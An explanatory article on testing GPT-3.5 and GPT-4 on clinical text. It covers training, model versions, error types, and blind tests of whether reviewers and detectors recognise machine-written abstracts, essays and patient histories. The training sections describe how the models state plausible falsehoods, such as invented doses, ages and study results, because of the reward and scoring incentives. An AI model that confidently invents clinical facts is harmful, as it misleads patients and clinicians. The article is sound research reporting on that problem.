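# GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on clinical text: errors, outdated knowledge, style, and whether experts can tell

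## What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were, and how their clinical writing was tested

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were large language models, computer programs that produce text, developed by the American company OpenAI. GPT-3.5 reached the public on 30 November 2022 inside ChatGPT, a website where anyone could type a question and get an answer. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023 for paying subscribers. OpenAI built neither for medicine, but from late 2022 researchers tested them on clinical text, which here means research abstracts, patient histories, replies to patients' questions, radiology reports, treatment advice, and discharge summaries (the account of a hospital visit that goes home with the patient).

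The researchers mostly wanted to know whether the text was correct and whether a reader could tell that a machine had written it. Both questions require some background on how the models work and which model a study used.

### How the models produce text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Generating a 300-word discharge summary takes several hundred of these steps.

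The probabilities come from training on an enormous body of text. At each point the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | text so far).

Nothing in that formula measures whether a statement is true. After the words "the usual starting dose is", a number and a unit are almost certain to follow, and a model can learn that pattern from thousands of sentences about other drugs. The right number for a given drug may appear in the training text once or twice, or never. The model still assigns probabilities to possible doses, and it can write a wrong dose as fluently as a right one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this is a statistical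 effect of next-word training, which creates a pressure towards plausible falsehoods.

A model with only this training continues text but does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI turned GPT-3.5 into a chat assistant by adding a second stage based on human judgement, described in the post that launched ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022). Trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to build a reward model, a second program that estimates how highly a trainer would rate an answer, and used its scores to train the chat model to give answers that people would like. GPT-4 went through the same kind of training.

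People can quickly judge whether an answer is clear and thorough, but checking whether it is true takes longer and often requires expertise. The launch post listed "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers among the model's faults, and gave as one reason that this stage of training had no source of truth to check against. Another reason is that the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, while the sample answers reflect what the trainer knows. If a trainer writes the correct dose of a drug into a sample conversation, but the model didn't learn that dose in its first training, the example pushes the model towards stating doses whether or not it has learned them. OpenAI had also found that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

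The ratings also affected style. The model was often too wordy and overused certain phrases, which OpenAI attributed partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. The same reward model shaped its answers for every user and subject. ChatGPT's notes therefore all start from the same writing habits, whereas each physician has their own. Only the prompt (the instruction the user types) makes a ChatGPT note depart from those habits.

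The remaining weakness is outdated knowledge. A model's training data contain little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff, which was September 2021 for GPT-3.5 and the first versions of GPT-4. Ordinary use does not update the model, so a physician who asked GPT-3.5 in December 2023 about treatment got an answer based on literature more than two years old.

Developers' own scoring makes the guessing worse. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, guessing scores better on average only when the chance of being right exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*), which is one half for a one-point penalty and three quarters for a three-point penalty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues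 for adding such penalties to the widely used tests themselves, because a few extra tests would leave the main incentive in place.

### The website, the programming interface and the versions

"ChatGPT" in a medical paper can mean several models. OpenAI decides which version runs on the website. Its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* list four changes to the model in ChatGPT's first eleven weeks, on 15 December 2022 and on 9 January, 30 January and 13 February 2023. OpenAI said two of them would improve factual accuracy. If a paper reports using "ChatGPT in January 2023" without giving the day, the model could be any of three versions.

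From 14 March 2023 the type of account mattered too, because subscribers could choose GPT-4 and free users could not. Subscribers also got a trial version of web search in May 2023, lost it on 3 July and got it back on 27 September, when OpenAI announced that ChatGPT was no longer limited to data from before September 2021. Web search is a form of retrieval, which means giving a model documents or search results to use when it answers. A GPT-4 answer from the website in October 2023 may have used web search, depending on what the researcher had selected in a menu.

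The other route is the programming interface, or API, through which a researcher's own software sends text to a model and receives the reply. OpenAI made GPT-3.5 available through the API in March 2023 (*Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*) and opened GPT-4 to all paying API customers that July (*GPT-4 API general availability*). API users choose a model by name. A name with a date, such as gpt-4-0613, selects a fixed version, or snapshot, which is meant to keep performance and behaviour consistent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo*. A name without a date selects whichever version OpenAI currently recommends. For instance, gpt-3.5-turbo was due to switch from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 version on 16 February 2024. Each reply included the exact version name, so researchers who used the API could record it.

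The table gives the main versions. The digits at the end of most names are the month and day of the version.

| Version | Release (date in the name) | Knowledge cutoff | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 1 March 2023 | September 2021 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 13 June 2023 | September 2021 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 6 November 2023 | September 2021 | 28 September 2026 |
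| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 25 January 2024 | September 2021 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-0314 | 14 March 2023 | September 2021 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 13 June 2023 | September 2021 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview (GPT-4 Turbo) | 6 November 2023 | April 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview (GPT-4 Turbo) | 25 January 2024 | December 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 9 April 2024 | December 2023 | 23 October 2026 |

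The shutdown dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and most of the cutoffs come from the February 2024 edition of its *Models*. The cutoff for the April 2024 version comes from a later OpenAI catalogue. That catalogue also lists December 2023 as the cutoff for gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613, which cannot be right because both were in use months earlier.

A recently released model can still have old training data. Two of the versions are dated 25 January 2024, but the GPT-4 version had training data up to December 2023, while the GPT-3.5 version's data stopped in September 2021. A study that tested "the latest GPT-3.5" on a guideline from 2022 was therefore using a model whose training data ended before the guideline was published.

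OpenAI removed GPT-4 from the ChatGPT website at the end of April 2025, as TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* reported, but kept it available through the programming interface for another year and a half. By November 2026, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included any version in the table. Researchers can no longer repeat an early experiment on the same model through OpenAI's standard service.

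### Kinds of error

Hallucination usually means content that a model invents, and it covers two faults that need different checks. One is a statement that the source doesn't support. For example, GPT-4 might condense an emergency department note into a discharge summary and add a cardiology appointment in two weeks that the note doesn't mention. The appointment may be medically sensible, but nobody booked it, and the patient may wait for a letter that never comes. Anyone who has the note can catch this error by comparing it with the summary.

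If a patient asks for the usual dose of a drug and the model gives ten times the correct amount, the answer is a factual error, meaning a false claim about the world. There is no note to compare it with, so catching the error takes a pharmacist or a reference book. If the model had instead faithfully copied a wrong dose from the hospital's note, the mistake would be the hospital's, because the model would have invented nothing.

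An outdated answer was correct under earlier evidence or guidelines but no longer is. For example, a model might recommend the first-choice drug from a 2020 guideline after a 2022 revision has replaced it. A grader using the current guideline will mark that answer wrong. If the study then counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, it mixes two problems with different remedies. Retrieval can give the model the new guideline, but it does less to stop a model from inventing appointments that aren't in the note it was given.

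An omission is relevant information in the source that the generated text leaves out, such as a penicillin allergy that is recorded in the note but missing from the summary. Omissions are hard to spot because the text contains no false sentence. Treatment advice has no source note, but it can also leave out important information. *Systematic analysis of ChatGPT, Google search and Llama 2* (Sandmann, Riepenhausen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 110 cases from German medical casebooks, and two physicians scored the answers from one to five. One patient had a pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour that raises blood pressure. The models' answers correctly named two types of drug, alpha blockers and beta blockers, but did not stress that the beta blocker must never be given first, because without the alpha blocker it can raise blood pressure further. When the researchers entered the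 question again later, under the same model version, the answer gave the right order. GPT-4's median treatment score across all the cases was 4.5 out of 5, so a high median score does not rule out a dangerous omission in a single answer.

Error rates also depend on what a study counts. If 100 discharge summaries have 20 statements each, and 40 of the summaries contain one invented statement, the error rate is 2% of statements but 40% of summaries. The second figure is closer to what a patient would care about.

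### Measuring whether anyone can tell

In a blind test, readers judge texts without knowing who or what wrote them. A detector is software that scores how likely each text is to be machine-written. Some detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text.

Accuracy, the share of correct judgements, is the simplest measure. With 50 human texts and 50 machine texts, a reader who flips a coin will get about 50 right. A score of 58 is only weak evidence of skill, since coin flipping gives between 40 and 60 correct answers more than 95% of the time. Also, 50% is the right baseline only for an even mix. If 80 of the 100 texts came from a machine, a reader could score 80% by answering "machine" every time.

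Accuracy doesn't distinguish between missing a machine text and wrongly flagging a human one, so careful studies also report sensitivity and the false positive rate. Sensitivity is the share of machine texts that the reader flags as machine-written, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that the reader flags. A reader who flags 35 of the 50 machine texts and 10 of the 50 human ones has a sensitivity of 70%, a false positive rate of 20% and an accuracy of 75%. Outside an experiment, every false positive puts a person under unfair suspicion, so a detector that has only high sensitivity is not much use to a journal or a medical school.

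A detector's user has to choose a threshold score above which a text counts as machine-written. A lower threshold catches more machine texts but also flags more human ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Even a high AUROC, such as 0.9, does not determine the false positive rate at the threshold the user chooses.

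F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are machine-written:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the proportion of machine-written texts in the test set. On 500 machine and 500 human texts, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate would flag 450 machine texts and 25 human ones, giving a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. On 100 machine and 900 human texts, the same detector would flag 90 machine texts and 45 human ones, and its precision would drop to 67% and its F1 to 0.77.

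Interpreting a published F1 therefore requires knowing the mix of human and machine texts in the test set. *Differentiating ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Medical Texts* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported an F1 above 95% for its best detector. The dataset had 2,200 human texts and 8,800 ChatGPT texts for each of two kinds of writing, medical abstracts and radiology reports. On a test set with those proportions, a program that called every text machine-written would score 89%, compared with 67% on an even mix.

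Whether readers can distinguish generated text from human writing depends on the reader, the kind of text and the prompt. Liao and colleagues trained their detector on 70% of their collection before running it on the test texts, whereas no radiologist gets such preparation before reading a colleague's report. They also showed ChatGPT a sample text and had it continue another, because continuation produces more human-like writing than asking the model to rephrase a text or answer a question.

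## Research abstracts: reviewers and a detector against ChatGPT

Researchers who test whether readers can spot machine-written medical abstracts still compare their results with an experiment from ChatGPT's first month. *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts with detectors* (Gao, Howard and colleagues, 2023) went online as a preprint on 27 December 2022, according to infoDOCKET's *New Preprint* (2022), and the journal version followed in April 2023, six weeks after GPT-4 came out. Gao and Howard's team took 50 abstracts from recent issues of *Nature Medicine*, *JAMA*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*, and had ChatGPT write its own version of each.

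The 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, generated the abstracts. The prompt opened with "Please write a scientific abstract for the article", gave the title, and asked for the style of the journal, with a link to the article. ChatGPT couldn't open web pages. The articles were also published more than a year after the model's knowledge cutoff, so its training data can't have contained them. ChatGPT had only the title and the journal's name, and it made up everything else, including the results.

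ChatGPT invented believable patient numbers. They were usually large when the real study's were large (the logarithms of the two sizes had a correlation of 0.76). For instance, hypertension studies enrol far more patients than monkeypox studies, and the generated abstracts followed that pattern. ChatGPT did worse on format, with only 8 of the 50 abstracts using the named journal's headings.

### What the software and the reviewers caught

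Gao and colleagues first ran all 100 abstracts through the GPT-2 Output Detector, a free program OpenAI built in 2019 to recognize text from GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-3.5. The detector gives each text a "fake" score between 0.02% and 99.98%. The median score was 99.98% for the generated abstracts and 0.02% for the real ones, and the AUROC was 0.94.

The detector's accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. The best threshold for these abstracts, a score of 1.46%, gave a sensitivity of 86% and a false positive rate of 6%. Few editors would treat a 2% score as a sign of machine authorship. A quarter of the generated abstracts scored below about 13%, so an editor who acted only on scores above 50% would have missed at least that many. Scientific American, reporting on the preprint, said that the detector had spotted 66% of the generated abstracts, probably a result of a stricter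 threshold. The researchers chose the 1.46% threshold after seeing the scores of the same 100 abstracts, and a threshold chosen that way usually does worse on new texts.

Plagiarism software didn't help identify the generated abstracts, because it looks for passages that match existing text and ChatGPT writes new sentences. On iThenticate, a paid service that many publishers use, the median similarity score was 27 for the generated abstracts and 100 for the real ones. The real abstracts scored that high only because they were already online. A genuine new manuscript would also score low, so the software can't distinguish it from an invented one.

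The reviewers were four members of the research team who were used to reading scientific abstracts. Each read 25. For every title, a coin flip decided which of two reviewers got the real abstract and which got the generated one. The reviewers knew that the set contained both kinds, but not which abstracts were generated.

| | Reviewer answered "generated" | Reviewer answered "original" |
|---|---|---|
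| 50 generated abstracts | 34 | 16 |
| 50 real abstracts | 7 | 43 |

The reviewers correctly identified 68% of the generated abstracts (95% confidence interval about 54% to 79%) and mistook 14% of the real abstracts for generated ones (7% to 26%). The intervals are wide because the samples were small.

The reviewers described the texts they suspected as superficial, vague and formulaic. They also relied on details such as trial registration numbers and variant spellings. The detector gave about the same scores to the generated abstracts that the reviewers caught and the ones they missed, which suggests that the reviewers and the detector used different features.

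The reviewers' task was probably easier than an editor's, for two reasons. They were looking for machine-written text, whereas ordinary journal reviewers in 2022 were not. The researchers also used ChatGPT's first answer unedited, while someone trying to cheat might have reworded the prompt or edited the result. Gao and colleagues concluded that they had probably underestimated what ChatGPT could do.

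### How often an accusation would be right

An editor who receives an accusation wants to know how likely it is to be correct, which is the precision. If a share *g* of all abstracts is generated, Gao's reviewers would have a precision of:

precision = 0.68*g* / (0.68*g* + 0.14(1 − *g*))

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 abstracts and half are generated. The reviewers would correctly flag 340 generated abstracts and wrongly flag 70 genuine ones, so 83% of their flags would be correct. If only 100 of the 1,000 were generated, equally skilled reviewers would correctly flag 68 and wrongly flag 126, so only 35% of their flags would be correct. With ten generated abstracts in 1,000, the figure would fall to about 5%.

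When generated texts are rare, the accuracy of accusations depends more on the false positive rate than on the share of generated texts caught. If one abstract in ten were generated, reviewers who caught every generated abstract would still be right in only 44% of their accusations. If they caught no more than they do now but halved their false positive rate to 7%, they would be right in 52%. The detector at its best threshold would be right in 61%, so about four in ten of its accusations would still be against innocent authors.

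The share of abstracts that are generated varies by journal and year. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector over submissions to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research and flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024. At that share, Gao's reviewers would be right 59% of the time when they called an abstract generated. Even this estimate is too high, because the detector couldn't distinguish abstracts written by a model from those a model had only translated or edited, and Gao's reviewers weren't tested on the latter.

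### Medical student essays

Doru, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, tested whether readers can more easily tell AI text from human text when it is longer than an abstract's few hundred words, and whether knowing the subject helps. They collected 18 German essays that doctoral students at Ruhr University Bochum had written before ChatGPT's release. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 then wrote a counterpart to each, with the same title and outline, one section at a time. The researchers gave both texts the same font and layout but did not change the wording, spelling or citation style.

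Between May and August 2023, 35 experts each received two pairs of essays and had a week to decide which essay in each pair came from ChatGPT. Twenty-two were medical experts, mostly paediatricians, and 13 were humanities scholars experienced in analysing texts. One decision was not included, which left 69.

The experts were right in 48 of them, or 70%. Guessing would have got about 35 right. The medical experts scored 72% and the humanities scholars 65%, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither familiarity with the topic nor earlier experience with ChatGPT made a clear difference. Experts who felt rather sure were right 73% of the time and unsure ones 62%, which could also be chance. All the humanities scholars read the same two pairs of essays, so their score depends heavily on how typical those four essays were, which further weakens the comparison between the two professions.

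The 70% from Doru's experts and the 68% from Gao's reviewers measure different things. Gao's reviewers judged one text at a time, and their overall accuracy was 77%. Doru's experts compared two texts on the same topic, knowing that exactly one came from a machine. The share of correct choices in such pairs corresponds to an AUROC, so their result is equivalent to about 0.70, against 0.94 for the old detector on Gao's abstracts. The languages and texts differ, but longer texts and a direct comparison evidently didn't make experts reliable detectors. The paired design also can't show how often experts would accuse a student when judging a single essay, as they normally would.

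The experts explained their choices in terms of style, and only 3 of their 187 reasons concerned errors of content. Twenty of the 22 remarks about repetition referred to the essay the expert took for ChatGPT's, as did 12 of the 14 about redundancy and 21 of the 24 about the common thread of the argument. One humanities scholar described smooth transitions between sentences in a text that taught the reader nothing. The experts tended to think a student had written an essay if it had spelling mistakes, varied sentences, specialist terms or a citation style that changed halfway through.

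These remarks show what readers associate with ChatGPT, but Doru and colleagues found that the cues did not reliably predict a correct answer. Some of the repetition may also come from how the researchers made the texts, since a model that writes an essay in separate sections can easily make the same point twice.

The experts also graded each essay on the German school scale. The humanities scholars gave ChatGPT better marks than the students for language but rated the students' essays higher for academic quality. Medical experts who had identified the authors correctly gave the students better marks for fluency, logic and scientific quality. Both groups graded the essays after deciding who had written them, so an expert may have marked an essay down because they thought it came from a machine. Many of those who guessed wrong said afterwards that they had expected too much of ChatGPT or too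 little of the students.

### Later blind tests

Other tests of the early chatbots gave widely varying results. In *A Study on Distinguishing ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Orthopaedic Abstracts by Reviewers*, Makiev, Asimakidou and colleagues (2023) gave seven reviewers 21 abstracts. Orthopaedic residents classified 35% correctly and professors 32%, both worse than chance, while a reader from outside the specialty classified 76% correctly. In *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard*, eight experts were 54% accurate on spine surgery abstracts. But in *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*, eight experts were 93% accurate on abstracts of laboratory research.

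The format may explain part of that last result. The experts rated the real abstracts much higher for quality than the generated ones (8.1 out of 10, against 4.7), but the gap almost disappeared when the abstracts had four set subheadings. Many medical journals require such subheadings, which make clumsy writing less likely.

The closest recent counterpart to Gao's experiment is *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote abstracts for 15 published urology studies. Eight urologists judged all 60 abstracts, including the 15 originals. They recognized 49% of the machine-written abstracts and wrongly attributed 38% of the human ones to AI. They recognized GPT-5.5's abstracts most often (57%), followed by Gemini's (51%) and Claude's (40%).

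At those rates, an accusation would be right 57% of the time if half the abstracts were generated and 13% of the time if one in ten were. The urologists agreed with one another no more than expected by chance, and their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right, so an editor couldn't have improved accuracy by asking for a second opinion or trusting the most confident reviewer.

Better models are only part of the explanation. Gao's ChatGPT had only a title and had to invent the study, whereas Hack's models received the text of the real study and could report its findings. Seven of the eight urologists were still residents. Hack's human abstracts dated from 2025 and 2026, so their authors may have used AI to edit some of them, and a few of the accusations counted as wrong may have been partly right. Gao's originals dated from the first weeks after ChatGPT's release or just before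 it, when AI editing was much less likely.

Much as in 2022, the urologists suspected texts that seemed generic and lacked clinical detail. Yet the abstracts by GPT-5.5, the model they caught most often, contained about twice as many numbers as those by humans or the other models. Hack and colleagues suggest that the density of numbers may itself have seemed mechanical.

Other recent tests had similar results. Hack and colleagues describe an otolaryngology study in which twenty clinicians judged abstracts from four models and were right 45% of the time. They also describe a contest run by the journal *Stroke* in which reviewers of essays scored exactly 50%. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, used GPT-4o on the introductions of 30 articles about healthcare simulation (training clinicians in staged scenarios).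 Five experienced raters sorted each text into one of five categories, from wholly human to wholly AI. They were right 19% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. They called 13 of the 30 wholly human texts wholly AI, but only 3 of the 30 texts that GPT-4o had written from a title alone.

Gao's result for human readers therefore hasn't held up for abstracts. Whole articles may still give readers more clues. In *Blinded by the Bot*, Hack, Attal and colleagues tested reviewers on otolaryngology review articles. The reviewers recognized 93% of the human manuscripts and 86% of those by Gemini 2.0, which invented many of its citations, but they mistook half of GPT-4's manuscripts for human work.

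Asking GPT-4 whether ChatGPT wrote an abstract doesn't work either. In *Can ChatGPT Recognize Its Own Writing in Scientific Abstracts?*, GPT-4 misclassified nearly half of 200 abstracts and often changed its answer when the researchers asked again.

### Detectors and false accusations

Detection software has kept up better than human readers, at least on unedited text. *Characterizing the Increase in Artificial Intelligence Content Detection in Oncology Scientific Abstracts* (Howard, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial detectors on 200 cancer abstracts that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written from titles. The detectors caught between 96% and 99.5% of them. The team included two of Gao's co-authors and, as in Gao's experiment, set the detection thresholds on the same texts it tested. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) used newer models, OpenAI's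 o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, on abstracts from computing, education and the social sciences. GPTZero missed about 3% of the generated abstracts, and DetectGPT missed 52%.

The detectors differ just as much in how often they flag human authors:

| Detector | Human-written abstracts | Wrongly flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Output Detector | 50, medical, 2022 | 6% | Gao and colleagues |
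| ZeroGPT | 60, spine surgery | 21.7% | *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard* |
| GPTZero | 100, cancer, 2018–2019 | 0% | Howard and colleagues |
| Originality.ai | 100, cancer, 2018–2019 | 0% | Howard and colleagues |
| Sapling | 100, cancer, 2018–2019 | 1% | Howard and colleagues |
| GPTZero | 72, non-medical, up to 2021 | 0% | Pratama |
| ZeroGPT | 72, non-medical, up to 2021 | 16.7% | Pratama |
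| DetectGPT | 72, non-medical, up to 2021 | 31.9% | Pratama |
| Unnamed tool | 18,467, cancer, 2021–2022 | 0.22% | Evanko and Di Natale |

Zero false positives out of 72 or 100 is compatible with a true rate of a few per cent, which would still produce many false accusations at a large journal. The last row is much stronger evidence, because all 18,467 manuscripts were submitted before ChatGPT existed. Running several detectors and acting on any alarm increases false positives. In Pratama's test, 44% of the human abstracts were flagged by at least one of the three detectors.

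*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites work by Liang and colleagues, who found that several detectors were biased against non-native writers of English, including the GPT-2 detector that Gao and colleagues had used. Non-native writers' English often has low perplexity, meaning that its wording is predictable, and detectors tend to associate predictable wording with machines. Gao's real abstracts came from five elite journals with professional editors, so the experiment had little chance of exposing this bias. Turnitin, which sells detection software, replied that it found a significant difference only in texts under 300 words, a category that includes many abstracts.

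Pratama found no such gap in the untouched abstracts, where native and non-native authors were equally likely to trigger at least one detector. The gap appeared when o1 and Gemini edited those abstracts for readability, which many journals allow. GPTZero, the most accurate of the three, labelled 25% of the polished abstracts by non-native authors as entirely AI-written, compared with 11% for native authors. Wang, Jairath and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished writing boosts the risk*, raised the same concern about dermatology manuscripts.

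This affects how to interpret the higher rates at journals. Evanko and Di Natale found that authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have their text flagged. Their detector flagged almost nobody before ChatGPT, so most of the later flags probably reflect real use of AI. Counts of telltale words in published abstracts also indicate growing use. But the detector flags both authors who used a model to correct the English of a genuine study and those who used one to invent a study.

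Editing by a human can also change a detector's score. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native authors with their professionally edited versions. The false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%, and the same edits raised scores on some detectors and lowered them on others. An author therefore can't know whether editing will raise or lower the score from a journal's detector.

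Editing machine writing or having the model imitate an author also makes it harder to detect. When Howard and colleagues joined an AI-written background section to human-written methods and results, the three detectors caught 16% to 48% of the mixed abstracts. The research group Epoch AI tested 2026 versions of three leading detectors. According to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, the detectors caught nearly all plain AI text but missed about a quarter of the scientific texts in which a model had copied a particular author's style.

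## Patient histories and case assessments: physicians guess the author

A patient's history is harder to check than a study's abstract, because usually only the doctor and the patient heard the conversation it describes. In *Comparison of History of Present Illness Summaries*, Nayak and colleagues (2023) tested how well ChatGPT writes the history of present illness, the part of a medical note that tells how the current problem began and developed. They also tested whether physicians could recognize the histories ChatGPT wrote.

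*AI gets better at writing patient histories when physicians engineer the prompts* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2023) describes a study in which ChatGPT and four senior residents (doctors in specialist training) wrote patient histories from three fictional interview scripts, each about a different type of chest pain. Thirty attending physicians, who supervise residents, graded the histories without knowing who wrote them and guessed whether each came from a resident or ChatGPT.

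### Three prompts and the best draft

The researchers first spent three rounds improving the prompt. They initially told ChatGPT to read the interview and write a history without abbreviations, according to Medical Xpress' *AI came close to residents, medical students with clinical reasoning in studies* (2023). In each round, ChatGPT wrote 30 drafts, ten per script, and the researchers accepted only those in which they found no errors. They then revised the prompt for the next round. The acceptance rates in Healio's *Chatbot produces similar patient history summaries as internal medicine residents* (2023) correspond to 3 of 30 drafts in the first round, 1 in the second and 13 in the third.

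The most common error was an invented age or gender, which none of the scripts specified. Written histories usually open with both, so a model trained to predict the next word will probably supply them even when the patient hasn't mentioned them. An invented age is a serious error for a patient with chest pain, because a heart attack is much less likely at 25 than at 70.

Even the final prompt produced errors in 17 of 30 drafts, but the physicians didn't see a typical draft. The researchers picked one draft per script from the last round, and Healio lists among the study's limitations that only the top responses went into the comparison. If they had drawn the three drafts at random, the chance that all three were free of errors would have been about 8% (0.433³). With ten drafts to choose from, at least one will be free of errors 99.7% of the time. Even the first prompt, which failed nine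 times out of ten, would yield an error-free draft in about 65% of batches of ten. (These figures assume that the drafts were independent and the scripts equally hard.)

Choosing the best draft therefore hides most of the model's unreliability. It also removes clues to the author, since a history that gives an age when the other four don't would stand out. To get the same quality in practice, a physician would have to check up to ten drafts against the interview, which would take longer than writing the history. A fairer test would use a random draft, or let each resident submit the best of ten.

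The researchers also developed the prompt on the same three scripts they used in the blind test, so it would probably do worse on a new interview, especially one that isn't about chest pain. Cary Gross of Yale, who co-wrote a commentary on the study, told Medical Xpress that people in the real world won't engineer the best prompt.

The prompt may not explain all of the improvement in the third round. Advisory Board's *How is ChatGPT at taking clinical notes?* (2023) identifies the model as the GPT-3.5 version of 9 January 2023, while Contemporary Pediatrics dates the work to January and February. OpenAI updated the model on the ChatGPT website on 30 January. If the third round came after that date, the update could account for some of the improvement.

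### Grades and guesses

Each attending physician read five histories, four by residents and one by ChatGPT, and graded each on detail, succinctness and organization, for a maximum total of 15 points. The residents' histories averaged 12.18 and ChatGPT's averaged 11.23. More than half of that gap came from detail, where the residents averaged 4.13 and ChatGPT 3.57. The grades didn't include accuracy, so a history with an invented age could still have scored full marks.

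The physicians guessed the author correctly 61% of the time. Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT's clinical notes indistinguishable from medical residents, Stanford study finds* turned this into a headline. Thirty physicians with five histories each made 150 guesses, of which about 92 were right. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

0.61 ± 1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 150)

or about 53% to 69%, close to the published 53% to 68%. Both exclude 50%, so on this reckoning the physicians did better than coin flipping and "indistinguishable" is too strong.

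But 50% is a poor baseline here, because four in five of the histories came from residents. A physician who answered "resident" every time would have scored 80%. If *s* is the share of ChatGPT's histories that the physicians recognized and *f* is the share of residents' histories that they wrongly attributed to ChatGPT, then

accuracy = 0.2*s* + 0.8(1 − *f*)

Physicians who attributed 32% of the histories to ChatGPT at random would score 61%. The 92 correct guesses could mean that the physicians identified all 30 appearances of a ChatGPT history and wrongly attributed 58 of the 120 appearances of residents' histories to ChatGPT, or that they identified none and wrongly attributed 28. The 61% therefore doesn't show whether physicians could tell the histories apart, which would require separate figures for *s* and *f*.

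The confidence interval is also too narrow because it was calculated as if the 150 guesses were independent. A physician who misunderstands how ChatGPT writes may get several of the five histories wrong for the same reason, and the 30 guesses about ChatGPT's work concerned only three texts.

### Sixteen ophthalmologists and thirteen cases

*Analysis of ChatGPT Responses to Ophthalmic Cases* (Chen, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly how much physicians differ from one another. The study used 17 teaching cases that an ophthalmologist at the Medical College of Wisconsin had written for students, each with a history, examination findings, and a discussion of the diagnosis and treatment. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the history and findings, told it to act like an expert ophthalmologist, and asked for a discussion in the same format as the original.

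ChatGPT got the main diagnosis right in 15 of the 17 cases. In the other two, it called a ruptured eyeball a corneal laceration, and it recognized a child's misaligned eyes but missed the amblyopia (poor vision from disuse of an eye). In two of the 15, it added a condition that wasn't in the findings, a cataract in one patient and a pituitary tumour in the other. The researchers dropped all four cases from the blind test.

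Sixteen ophthalmologists from the University of California, San Diego then compared the two discussions of each remaining case and said which one ChatGPT had written. They were right 77.9% of the time, versus 50% expected from guessing. Selection mattered less here than in Nayak's study. If the ophthalmologists had also recognized ChatGPT in all four dropped cases, their accuracy would have risen only to 83%.

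Their individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. If all 16 had been equally skilled, luck over 13 cases would have produced only about 12. The usual correction for repeated judgments multiplies the variance of the average by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of judgments per reader and *ρ* is the correlation between two judgments by the same reader. The ophthalmologists' scores imply a *ρ* of about 0.36. Treating their 208 judgments as independent gives an interval of 72% to 84%, while allowing for the differences between readers gives about 64% to 92%. The ophthalmologists still clearly beat chance. With the same correlation, the interval for Nayak's attending physicians would widen to about 49% to 73%, which includes coin flipping.

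The ophthalmologists commented mostly on relevance and style. ChatGPT's discussions received an average of 3.9 comments each about generic content, compared with 0.8 for the originals. The averages were 3.5 and 0.8 for odd syntax or tone, and 3.2 and 1.0 for irrelevant or missing information. Comments about inaccurate statements were about equally common for both versions (0.7 and 0.6), but the researchers had already removed the cases with a wrong diagnosis.

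Some cues came from the way the researchers set up the task. In the original case of an elderly woman with macular degeneration, the "Examination" section explained which tests such patients need and what they show. ChatGPT used the same heading to repeat this patient's findings, including her normal pupils. One ophthalmologist said the mention of her pupils was the giveaway, because a clinician wouldn't usually include normal pupils in a quick summary. Comments on two other cases also singled out the examination section, so a reader who noticed this difference once could have used it again. A prompt that explained what belonged under each heading might have made the test considerably harder.

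### What prompting and editing do to a blind test

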